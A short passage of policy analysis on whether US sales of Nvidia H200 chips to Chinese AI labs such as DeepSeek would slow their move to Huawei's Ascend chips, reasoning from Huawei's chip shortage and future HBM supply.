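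But the extra chips would also strengthen Chinese AI labs immediately. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* calls this a strategic dilemma for the US. Sales might also do little to slow the shift. DeepSeek's main libraries now run on both companies' hardware, so it could buy H200s and keep developing for Ascend.

The effect of Nvidia sales depends mainly on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. For now it is short of chips, so if DeepSeek bought Nvidia hardware, Huawei could sell the Ascend chips to someone else and its production would hardly change. The sales would mostly give DeepSeek more computing power. They would do more to slow the shift once Chinese HBM is plentiful and Huawei has to compete for buyers.
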